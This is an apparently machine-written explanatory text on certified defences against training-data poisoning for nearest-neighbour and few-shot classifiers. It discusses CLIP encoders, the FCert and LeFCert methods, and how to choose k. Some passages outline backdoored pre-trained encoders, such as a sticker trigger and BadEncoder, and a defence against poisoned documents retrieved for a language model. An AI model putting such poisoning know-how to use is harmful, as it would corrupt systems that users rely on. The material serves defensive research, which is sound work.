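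The result also depends heavily on k, which the user has to supply by hand. Li and colleagues do not state which values they used for this method, but the results give some indication. To certify any input at e = 180 on MNIST, k must have been at least 360, and on CIFAR-10 it must have been at least 300. On Iris, the fixed-k method certified none of the 15 inputs even at e = 1. A unanimous vote at k = 3 would have been enough to certify an input, and most of the inputs probably had one, so k was probably 1 or 2.

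To certify any input at the values of e in the table, the method needs k to be at least 32 on Digits, 194 on HAR and 380 on Letter. If k was also small on these datasets, the method could not have certified a single input, whatever the data. On Digits at e = 1, where a small k is enough, it certified 170 of the 180 inputs, only two fewer than the 2022 method.

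## Pre-trained features and small labelled sets

No choice of k helps much if an input's nearest neighbours belong to other classes. The features determine which examples are nearest, and developers can now take these features from a pre-trained encoder, a neural network trained on a very large dataset.

### How an encoder changes the neighbourhood

An encoder turns each input into a vector, which is a list of features. CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI, learned from 400 million images paired with text. Training moved each image's vector closer to the vector of its own text, so images that people describe in similar words end up close together. CLIP is likely to place a tabby on a sofa near a white kitten on grass, while HOG features may place them far apart because the two images have few edges in common.

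The encoder can bring the existing labelled examples of a class together without adding new ones. Suppose HOG features split the 5,000 cat photographs in CIFAR-10 into 25 groups of 200, each surrounded only by dogs. Under the cluster model, an input in the middle of one group gets the right label up to k = 399, and its certificate never exceeds 99. If an encoder merges the 25 groups into one, the same input gets the right label up to k = 9,999, and its certificate reaches 2,499 at k = 5,000.

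Better features also help when the neighbours still have different labels. If the correct label has 30% of 5,000 votes and the runner-up has 15%, the gap is 750 and the certificate is 374. An encoder that changes those shares to 60% and 10% raises the gap to 2,500 and the certificate to 1,249.

### The CLIP test on CIFAR-10

Jia and colleagues ran kNN on CIFAR-10 with k = 5,000, once with HOG features and once with CLIP vectors. At a poisoning size of 500, CLIP improved certified accuracy by 43.0% over HOG.

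The 43.0% figure could mean percentage points or a relative gain. Percentage points are more likely, because the same paper uses similar wording for rNN's 40.8% lead over partition aggregation, which can only be in points. If so, kNN certified at least 43% of the test photographs at e = 500 with CLIP, and at most 57% with HOG features.

The test did not hold clean accuracy fixed, so some of the gain may come from photographs that kNN mislabelled with HOG features even without an attack. It also used only one value of k, so it doesn't measure how much more slowly clean accuracy falls as k grows when the features are better.

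The result also does not widen kNN's lead over other defences. Bagging and partition aggregation could not certify any CIFAR-10 photograph at e = 500 with their earlier settings, but their models could have used CLIP vectors too.

### If the encoder is poisoned

Jia and colleagues assume that nobody has poisoned CLIP. The certificate depends on this assumption, because an attacker who controls the encoder can change every distance without touching a labelled example. Suppose a poisoned encoder places any photograph with a certain sticker among the trucks. A cat with the sticker may then have 5,000 trucks as its nearest neighbours, and kNN labels it a truck with a certificate of 2,499, even though the labelled data are intact and the poisoning size is therefore zero.

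Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) make the same assumption in *FCert*, a certified defence for small labelled sets, and give two reasons for leaving out attacks that could violate it. Targeted attacks on pre-training data, such as one by Carlini and Terzis, change the vectors of only a few chosen inputs, whereas *FCert* aims to bound accuracy over many test inputs. An untargeted attack by He, Zha and Katabi requires the attacker to compromise the whole pre-training set, which Wang and colleagues consider less realistic.

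That helps little if a defender needs to trust a single prediction, because the attacker may have chosen that input. It also leaves out backdoors, which can affect every input that contains the trigger. Three of the four researchers who proved the kNN certificate also developed BadEncoder, a backdoor attack on pre-trained encoders.

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) compares defences that could protect pre-training data. One of them, Deep k-NN, uses each example's average distance to its nearest neighbours to look for poisoned data. Wang and colleagues class it as an empirical defence, with no formal guarantee. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang got past a similar filter with a tight cluster of poisoned points. Wang and colleagues leave certification with a compromised encoder to future work.

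Switching from HOG features to CLIP therefore makes the classifier more tolerant of poisoned examples among the 50,000 labelled photographs, but the defender has to trust the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the encoder.

### The limit set by the number of examples per class

With a good encoder, a developer can do few-shot classification, building a usable classifier from a handful of labelled examples per class. Let S be the number of examples in each class. The winning label can receive at most S votes, so the vote gap is at most S for any k. When ties do not favour the winner, the certificate is at most ⌈S/2⌉ − 1, which is 2 for S = 5 and 4 for S = 10.

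Once k exceeds S, every further neighbour must vote for a wrong label. With five classes and S = 10, these are the best votes the right label can hope for:

| k | Best possible vote | Gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5–0–0–0–0 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10–0–0–0–0 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 10–3–3–2–2 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 | 10–5–5–5–5 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 | 10–8–8–7–7 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 10–10–10–10–10 | 0 | – |

At k = 50 the tie rule alone picks the label.

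To withstand a poisoning size of e, each class needs at least 2e + 1 examples. The limit is therefore about half the class size, which is 2,500 photographs on CIFAR-10 but only five here. Better features can bring more inputs up to this limit, but raising it requires more labelled examples.

### kNN with ten examples per class

Lai and colleagues compared their few-shot method, LeFCert, with kNN, partition aggregation and FCert. The image tests used CLIP, with ten labelled images in each of five classes. The attacker knows the data and the model and can change up to e of the 50 labelled images, including their labels, as long as each class still has ten images.

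On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot dataset of small photographs, clean and certified accuracy were:

| Method | CA(0) | CA(1) | CA(3) | CA(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| Partition aggregation | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |

Lai and colleagues state that LeFCert outperforms FCert, partition aggregation and kNN at e = 3 by 33%, 60% and 100%. These are relative differences, since LeFCert's 96% is 1.33 times FCert's 72%, 1.6 times partition aggregation's 60% and twice kNN's 48%. In percentage points, the leads are 24, 36 and 48.

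The test had ten rounds, each with one test image per class, so every percentage in the table is based on only 50 images. At e = 3, LeFCert certified 48 of them, FCert 36 and kNN 24.

Lai and colleagues do not state k for the kNN baseline, but they follow the evaluation of Wang and colleagues, who set k equal to S, so k was probably 10. This is consistent with the results on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, where kNN certified 9% of inputs at e = 4. That requires a gap of at least 8, and so at least eight neighbours. With k = 10, a certificate of 3 requires at least eight of the ten neighbours to have the right label, or seven if the tie rule helps.

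At e = 3, kNN had the lowest certified accuracy of the four methods on all five datasets, three of images and two of linked papers. One reason may be that kNN had no more voters than partition aggregation, whereas on the full CIFAR-10 training set it had more. Wang and colleagues gave partition aggregation S partitions, each with an average of one example per class, so the two methods had the same number of voters.

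However, the 60% figure for partition aggregation may be too high, because Lai and colleagues assume that each poisoned example changes only one model, but a modified example can change two.

### FCert: comparing distances

FCert, the method of Wang and colleagues, does not count votes. It works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from the input's vector to each of the S labelled examples in a class.
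2. Discard the M largest and the M smallest of these distances.
3. Average the rest.
4. Repeat for every class, and predict the one with the smallest average.

The trimming parameter M takes the place of k. It can be at most ⌊(S − 1)/2⌋, so that at least one distance remains.

An attacker who changes T examples in the predicted class raises that class's average distance most by moving the T nearest examples very far away. If T is no larger than M, FCert discards these fabricated distances because they are now the largest, and the distances it keeps come from T places farther along the original sorted list. In a rival class, the attacker lowers the average most by moving the T farthest examples right next to the input, so FCert keeps distances from T places nearer the start. If T is larger than M, a fabricated distance can enter the predicted class's average and make it as large as the attacker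 likes.

To certify a label against e changes, FCert checks every way of dividing those changes between the predicted class and one rival. The label is safe if the predicted class still has the smaller average in every case.

Suppose S = 5 and M = 2, which leaves only the middle distance. The labelled dogs lie at distances 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7 from the input, and the cats at 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9. FCert compares 3 with 8 and predicts dog. With two changes, the worst cases are:

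| Examples changed | Dog distance | Cat distance |
|---|---|---|
| two dogs | 7 | 8 |
| one dog, one cat | 4 | 8 |
| two cats | 3 | 6 |

Dog wins in every row, so the label is certified at e = 2. With k = 5, the neighbours in kNN are four dogs and one cat. That gap of 3 gives a certificate of only 1.

With two classes, an odd S and the largest possible M, FCert nevertheless always predicts the same label as kNN with k = S. If the middle dog is nearer than the middle cat, then at most two cats are nearer than the middle dog, so at least three of the five nearest examples are dogs. The kNN certificate is lower because it also covers an attacker who relabels dogs as cats, which would leave more cats than dogs. The few-shot papers exclude this attack by fixing the number of examples in each class. Under that restriction, kNN would also keep its predicted label after any two changes. If Wang,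 Lai and their colleagues used the kNN certificate without adjusting it to the weaker attacker, their results understate kNN's robustness.

With more than two classes, kNN and FCert can make different predictions. In kNN, all the classes share the same k votes, so a third class can reduce the number that go to the correct one. FCert compares the predicted class with each other class separately.

FCert can bring more inputs up to kNN's few-shot limit but cannot exceed that limit, because ⌊(S − 1)/2⌋ equals ⌈S/2⌉ − 1. Wang and colleagues also certify against a stronger attacker, who can change T examples in every class. Using CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 encoder, they tested 5 classes with 5 examples each, 10 with 10 and 15 with 15. FCert had higher certified accuracy than kNN, bagging and partition aggregation against both kinds of attacker. It also did better than the other certified defences at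 sorting newsgroup posts by topic.

### LeFCert: adding the class names

CLIP has a second encoder for text, which places phrases in the same space as images. Lai and colleagues use it to turn each class name into a vector, from a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". LeFCert gives each class the score

A + λ × B × D

and predicts the class with the lowest one. A is the sum of the distances from the input to the class's labelled images, after trimming as in FCert. B is the trimmed average distance from those images to the phrase, and D is the distance from the input to the phrase. λ is a constant, set to 25 in the main image tests. If λ is zero, LeFCert reduces to FCert.

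Poisoned images can change A and B but not D, which depends only on the input and the class name. The product λ × B × D can also make up most of the score. Suppose S = 10 and M = 4, so that two distances remain after trimming. If the images are 0.2 apart and each is 0.7 from the phrase, A is 0.4 and λ × B × D is 12.25.

Lai and colleagues want the text to have more weight when a class's labelled images lie close to its phrase. The distance formula instead gives it less weight, because B, which multiplies D, is small in that case.

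A classifier that used D alone would not use the labelled images, so poisoning them could not change its predictions. Its certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy at every poisoning size, including e = 5, where LeFCert's certified accuracy is zero. Lai and colleagues describe this approach, known as zero-shot classification, and say its performance is limited, but their results tables do not include it. It is therefore unclear how much of LeFCert's 96% at e = 3 depends on the labelled images.

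### Whether trimming costs clean accuracy

Raising M did not produce the trade-off that raising k does. Wang and colleagues found that a larger M gave higher certified accuracy, while clean accuracy was similar for every M they tested. In tests by Lai and colleagues, the largest possible M gave both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy, although they had expected a trade-off because trimming discards clean examples along with poisoned ones.

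The difference probably arises because a larger k brings in examples of other classes, whereas a larger M only discards distances within each class. A larger M leaves fewer examples in the average, two out of ten when S = 10 and M = 4, so the average varies more by chance. This matters little if the encoder places all the examples of a class at similar distances from the input.

FCert had lower clean accuracy than kNN on the two datasets of linked papers, with 71% against 74% on Cora and 53% against 59% on CiteSeer. Trimming may have contributed, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

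Protection ends abruptly once the attacker can change more than M examples per class. Wang and colleagues attacked FCert with 15 classes, 15 images in each and M = 5. Its accuracy was 94.0% with four poisoned images per class, 53.6% with six and 0% with eight.

### Weaker attackers and shared attacks

Lai and colleagues overcome the limit of 4 by assuming the attacker can make only small changes to each image, of at most 0.1 in Euclidean distance. Their variant for this case, LeFCert-LD, adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes the noise with an image-generating model, and averages the resulting vectors. With their settings, the attacker can move the averaged vector of a labelled image by at most about 0.08.

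On the tieredImageNet dataset, LeFCert-LD had a clean accuracy of 96% and certified 48% of inputs at e = 7, where kNN, partition aggregation and FCert certified none. The comparison is uneven, because the guarantees of those three methods cover an attacker who can replace an image entirely. The noise in LeFCert-LD can lower clean accuracy, which was 68% on CIFAR-FS, compared with 98% for LeFCert without noise.

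Another variant, LeFCert-C, certifies a whole test set jointly. It tries every way of dividing e changes among the classes, counts how many predictions each division could flip, and uses the highest count. Unlike the joint guarantee for rNN, this works when inputs share a predicted label. With 500 test inputs and e = 4, it raised certified accuracy from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS and from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet.

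### Robust averages in document retrieval

*RAGSentinel* (2026) applies a related idea to systems in which a language model answers questions using k retrieved documents. It calculates the geometric median of the documents' vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If k′ of the documents are poisoned and k′ is less than k/2, the distance between this point and the average of the clean vectors is at most

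k / (k − 2k′) × Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between any two of the retrieved vectors. With two poisoned documents, the factor in front of Δ is 5 for k = 5 and 1.25 for k = 20. Retrieving more documents therefore tightens the guarantee if Δ stays the same. But the additional documents match the question less closely and may lie farther apart, which increases Δ, so a larger k can have a cost here too.

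## Setting k or r for an expected number of poisoned examples

Better features let a classifier certify more inputs at a given k, but the defender still has to choose k or r. The best value depends on how many poisoned examples the defender expects and how much clean accuracy it can give up. The defender can use vote counts on held-out inputs to see how much clean accuracy each value would lose.

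### From a threat model to a set of curves

The defender starts with a threat model and a plausible number of poisoned examples, e. Suppose a mail filter stores 20,000 messages, and outsiders can submit up to ten messages per account. If the defender thinks one spammer could run five accounts unnoticed, e is 50. These accounts can only insert messages, so the insertion test would be enough if the store is clean today, and the removal test would be enough if it already contains the spam. The general certificate covers both cases and is the safe default.

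Next, the defender holds out some labelled examples that it has checked from the training set. For each one, it sorts the training examples by distance, nearest first, and keeps a running count of their labels. In the original mail filter example, the five nearest messages were spam, legitimate, spam, legitimate and legitimate. The running counts, spam to legitimate, are 1–0, 1–1, 2–1, 2–2 and 2–3. The third count is the vote for k = 3, and the fifth is the vote for k = 5. Since the third message lies at distance 3 and the fourth at distance 5, the third count is also the vote for any r from 3 to just under 5.

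One sorted list therefore gives the certificate for every k and every r. With 60,000 training examples and 2,000 held-out inputs, the software calculates 120 million distances. Trying a hundred values of k instead of one adds little work.

The defender uses these certificates to calculate the lower bound on CA(e) for each setting and plots it against e, with one curve per setting. Useful values of k start at 2e + 1. The defender can find a comparable r by taking the median distance from the held-out inputs to their kth neighbours, so that half of the inputs have at least k voters.

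The defender should choose the setting on one part of the held-out data and report its accuracy on another. Suppose ten settings all have a true CA(e) of 60%, and the defender measures each on 100 inputs. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would average about 67%. In practice the overestimate is smaller, because the settings are all measured on the same inputs and their errors are correlated.

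Poison already in the training set can change which k looks best even on trusted held-out examples, because their votes come from the training set. Cross-validation has much the same problem. If the training set is still clean, the defender can choose k now and keep it. If it may already be poisoned, the defender can draw the curves from a trusted sample of the training data. In a random tenth of the clean data, each cluster has about a tenth of its members, so k = 41 and e = 5 in the sample correspond roughly to k = 401 and e = 50 in the full set. The defender then fixes k and calculates the certificates from the full set.

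### Three selection rules

The simplest rule is to choose the k or r with the highest CA(e) at the expected number of poisoned examples, e. This rule ignores accuracy when nobody attacks, which may be most of the time.

A defender can instead set a floor on clean accuracy, discard every setting below it, and take the highest CA(e) among the rest.

The other option, which requires no estimate of e, is to choose the setting with the highest average certificate. Misclassified inputs must count as zero in this average. Otherwise, a wrong vote with a large margin, such as 9–2, would raise it.

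### Average robustness as a sum

The average certificate is closely related to the curves. Gao and colleagues define the robustness of a prediction as the smallest number of changes to the training set that makes it wrong, or zero if it is already wrong. They prove that

average robustness = Cor(0) + Cor(1) + Cor(2) + …

where Cor(e) is the share of inputs that keep the correct label when an attacker with e changes targets each input separately. An input with robustness 3 is still correct at e = 0, 1 and 2, so it counts in exactly three terms. Every input counts in as many terms as its robustness, and the sum of the shares is therefore the average.

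The five made-up inputs used earlier to explain certified accuracy show this. Four have the right label, with certificates of 5, 2, 1 and 0. With no help from a tie rule, their robustness is one higher, at 6, 3, 2 and 1. The mislabelled input has robustness 0, so the average is 2.4. The certified shares from e = 0 to e = 5 are 80%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, which also add up to 2.4.

The identity still helps when the defender has only lower bounds on its terms, because their sum is a lower bound on the total. Stopping the sum early also gives a lower bound, because no term is negative. The bounds must come from individual certification, however. A joint bound can exceed Cor(e), because it is computed for a single attack shared by all the inputs.

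Lai and colleagues report that on Cora, a dataset of linked scientific papers, kNN certified 74%, 58%, 37%, 20%, 9% and 0% of inputs at e = 0 to 5. These fractions sum to 1.98, so an attacker who targets one input at a time needs at least 1.98 changes on average. FCert had a lower clean accuracy of 71%, but its sum is 2.35. A defender who wants the highest guaranteed average would choose FCert, but one who requires a clean accuracy of 73% could not.

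If mislabelled inputs count as zero, the average certificate is the same sum minus its first term, which is clean accuracy. That term is at most 1, so the two averages nearly always rank settings in the same order.

### Where the rules disagree

For the four values of k in the table of pure clusters, the rules give these choices, with the lower bound on CA(e) in brackets:

| Rule | e = 4 | e = 10 | e = 50 | e = 200 |
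|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest CA(e) | 9 (100%) | 21 (80%) | 101 or 401 (40%) | 401 (20%) |
| Clean accuracy of at least 60% | 9 (100%) | 21 (80%) | 101 (40%) | none |
| Clean accuracy of at least 90% | 9 (100%) | none | none | none |
| Highest average certificate | 401 (40%) | 401 (40%) | 401 (40%) | 401 (20%) |

"None" means that no setting above the floor certifies any input at that e. The defender then has to lower the floor, find better data or features, or accept having no guarantee.

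At e = 50, k = 101 and k = 401 are tied, but only k = 101 meets the 60% floor, with a clean accuracy of 60% compared with 40% for k = 401.

The average certificates are 4, 8, 29.8 and 59.8, so k = 401 has by far the highest average even though it mislabels three inputs in five without an attack. Inputs from the clusters of 1,000 have a certificate of 200 at k = 401, which raises the average by more than the loss of several smaller certificates lowers it. A defender who expects ten poisoned examples gains nothing from tolerating 200 instead of ten.

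Stopping the sum at the largest plausible e removes this problem. Up to e = 10, the sums for the four values of k are 5, 8.8, 6.6 and 4.4, and k = 21 is best. Up to e = 50, the sums are 5, 8.8, 30.4 and 20.4, and k = 101 is best. Dividing each sum by the number of terms gives the average guaranteed accuracy if every e in the range is equally likely. Stopping the sum there is a better rule than the full average for a defender who knows only a range for e.

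The defender should also check the curve just beyond the expected e. With k = 21, the bound is 80% at e = 10 and zero at e = 11, so underestimating the attack by one example would remove every guarantee. In this model, any odd k from 21 to 39 certifies 80% at e = 10, and k = 31 does so up to e = 14. The extra margin does not reduce clean accuracy, but a defender who tests only four widely spaced values of k would not find it.

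How much clean accuracy to give up depends on how likely an attack is. With k = 9, the guaranteed accuracy is 100% without an attack and zero against 50 poisoned examples. With k = 101, the corresponding figures are 60% and 40%. If errors are equally harmful in both cases, k = 101 has the higher average guaranteed accuracy only when the chance of such an attack is above one half. A lower chance can justify k = 101 if errors under attack are more harmful, as they may be when an attacker chooses them.

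### The size of the training set

More training data helps much more when the attacker controls a fixed number of examples than when it controls a fixed share. Suppose the training set grows tenfold, so that the clusters hold 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples:

| Training set | e | k | CA(0) | CA(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 101 | 60% | 40% |
| Ten times larger, same number poisoned | 50 | 101 | 100% | 80% |
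| Ten times larger, same share poisoned | 500 | 1,001 | 60% | 40% |

If the mail filter gains ten times as many users while the spammer still has five accounts, the defender can keep k the same and gain accuracy. If the number of spammer accounts grows in proportion, k has to grow too, and the benefit disappears. When labels are noisy, some of the benefit remains, because the vote shares vary less by chance when more neighbours vote, even if the expected shares stay the same.

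### Rare classes

A large k can make a rare class impossible to predict while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stored messages are phishing, and the filter has only two labels. At k = 201, at most 100 of the 201 votes can be for phishing, so the filter mislabels every phishing message. If 1% of held-out messages are phishing, these errors lower clean accuracy by one percentage point, and the filter may still meet a 95% minimum.

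The defender should therefore draw a separate curve for each protected class and apply the floor to each curve. Wang and colleagues set k equal to the class size in their few-shot tests. By the same reasoning, when classes are unequal, k should probably be no larger than the smallest protected class. In the phishing example this limit is 100, so no phishing message can have a certificate above 49 unless the tie rule favours phishing.

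Giving phishing votes extra weight would let phishing win at a larger k, but planted examples labelled phishing would get the same extra weight. If each phishing vote counted 99 times, a single insertion could outweigh 98 legitimate votes. The certificate formula would also no longer apply, because it assumes equally weighted votes.

### Noisy labels and small validation sets

Label noise in the training set can raise the best k well above 2e + 1. In the earlier table for clusters with 25% noise, the first rule picks k = 21 for e = 2, and requiring at least 90% clean accuracy changes the choice to k = 11. The curves already reflect this noise, so the defender does not need to estimate it separately.

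Labels in the held-out data can also be wrong, which is a different problem because it can make a classifier appear less accurate than it is. If 5% of those labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right will appear to be 95% accurate, and an accuracy floor of 96% would rule it out.

A small validation set adds random error. For a true share q and v held-out inputs, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/v). At q = 80%, this is 4 percentage points with 100 inputs and 0.4 points with 10,000. Wang and colleagues averaged their few-shot results over 100 test inputs, in 20 batches of five, so a result of 80% is uncertain by about eight points, or two standard errors, in either direction.

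The difference between two settings depends only on the inputs that one certifies and the other does not. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, 30 are certified only at k = 21 and 20 only at k = 101. The difference is one percentage point with a standard error of 0.7, which is too small to show which setting is better, so the defender can reasonably choose the one with the higher clean accuracy.

Rare classes need extra held-out examples. A random set of 1,000 messages would contain only about ten phishing messages. Even if the filter certified all ten, the true share of phishing messages it can certify could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

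### What library defaults can certify

By default, scikit-learn's *KNeighborsClassifier* takes an equal vote among five neighbours, so it protects a prediction against at most two poisoned examples. That is about 0.003% of the MNIST training set, whereas Li and colleagues allowed for 180 poisoned examples. Even a certificate of 2 requires a fixed order for examples at equal distances, which the user has to supply.

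The library can also weight votes by inverse distance. One planted example close enough to the input can then outweigh the other votes, so the certificate formula does not apply at any k.

The default radius in scikit-learn's *RadiusNeighborsClassifier* is 1.0, again with equal votes and Euclidean distance. This radius does not limit the certificate, because the number of voters depends on the units of the features. With raw pixel values from 0 to 255, two images that differ by two levels in a single pixel are 2 apart, so nearly every neighbourhood would be empty and the software would stop with an error. If the features are vectors of length 1, a radius of 1.0 includes every training example within 60 degrees of the input, which could be thousands.

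In the documentation's example, the radius covers one training point from each of two classes. The tie goes to label 0, and one planted point with label 1 would change the prediction.

### How published studies set k

Researchers have mostly chosen k for purposes other than handling an expected number of poisoned examples. Jia and colleagues matched clean accuracy across methods, which is similar to setting a floor on it, but they did so to compare the methods fairly and had no particular attacker in mind. Li and colleagues chose k by cross-validation and set e to 2% of the training set for Iris, 1% for the medium-sized datasets, and 0.3% for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

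Lai and colleagues came closest to the procedure described here. They plotted each method's settings as points, with clean accuracy on one axis and certified accuracy on the other. A defender can apply a floor to such a plot by ignoring every point below it.

There appears to be no public account of operators setting k or r from certificates in a working system. The commercial uses of kNN that Li and colleagues list, such as video recommendation, involve the ordinary classifier. The procedure here follows from the vote-gap theorem and standard statistical practice, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

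### Whether more accurate classifiers are more vulnerable

Gao and colleagues observed that methods with high clean accuracy "might be more vulnerable" to targeted poisoning. If this held for kNN at every k, a defender could expect any loss of clean accuracy to come with tolerance of more poisoned examples.

They compared kNN on MNIST with logistic regression, a two-layer fully connected network, a two-layer convolutional network and AlexNet, a larger convolutional network. For each targeted digit, they added copies of that digit to the training set, labelled with the classifier's second choice, and measured accuracy as the number of copies grew. The neural networks were accurate without poisoning but less robust to it than kNN with a large k, which had lower clean accuracy but kept high accuracy under attack. They present these results only as curves, without accuracy figures.

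They also tried two common ways to reduce overfitting. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation penalises large weights. Both raised accuracy when there was no poisoning, but under attack these networks did worse than a network trained with neither.

Copies placed exactly at the target are close to the worst possible insertion attack on kNN. For the other methods, Gao and colleagues had no attack they could prove optimal, so a better one might lower those curves further. The test may therefore understate kNN's advantage.

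They suggest this happens because models that memorise their training data are easier to mislead at a single point. The explanation fits kNN well, because at k = 1 the classifier reproduces the label of every distinct training example, and a larger k reduces each example's influence.

A classifier that memorises more is not always more accurate. In the noisy clusters, clean accuracy and certified accuracy both rose from k = 1 to k = 11. The pattern that Gao and colleagues describe appears only above the k with the highest clean accuracy, and it ends once the extra neighbours belong mostly to other classes.

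A method with higher clean accuracy can also have higher certified accuracy. On tieredImageNet, Lai and colleagues report clean accuracies of 82% for kNN, 88% for partition aggregation, 92% for FCert and 98% for LeFCert. Certified accuracies at e = 3 followed the same order, at 56%, 66%, 70% and 92%. A defender therefore cannot infer tolerance from clean accuracy and has to measure both at each k.
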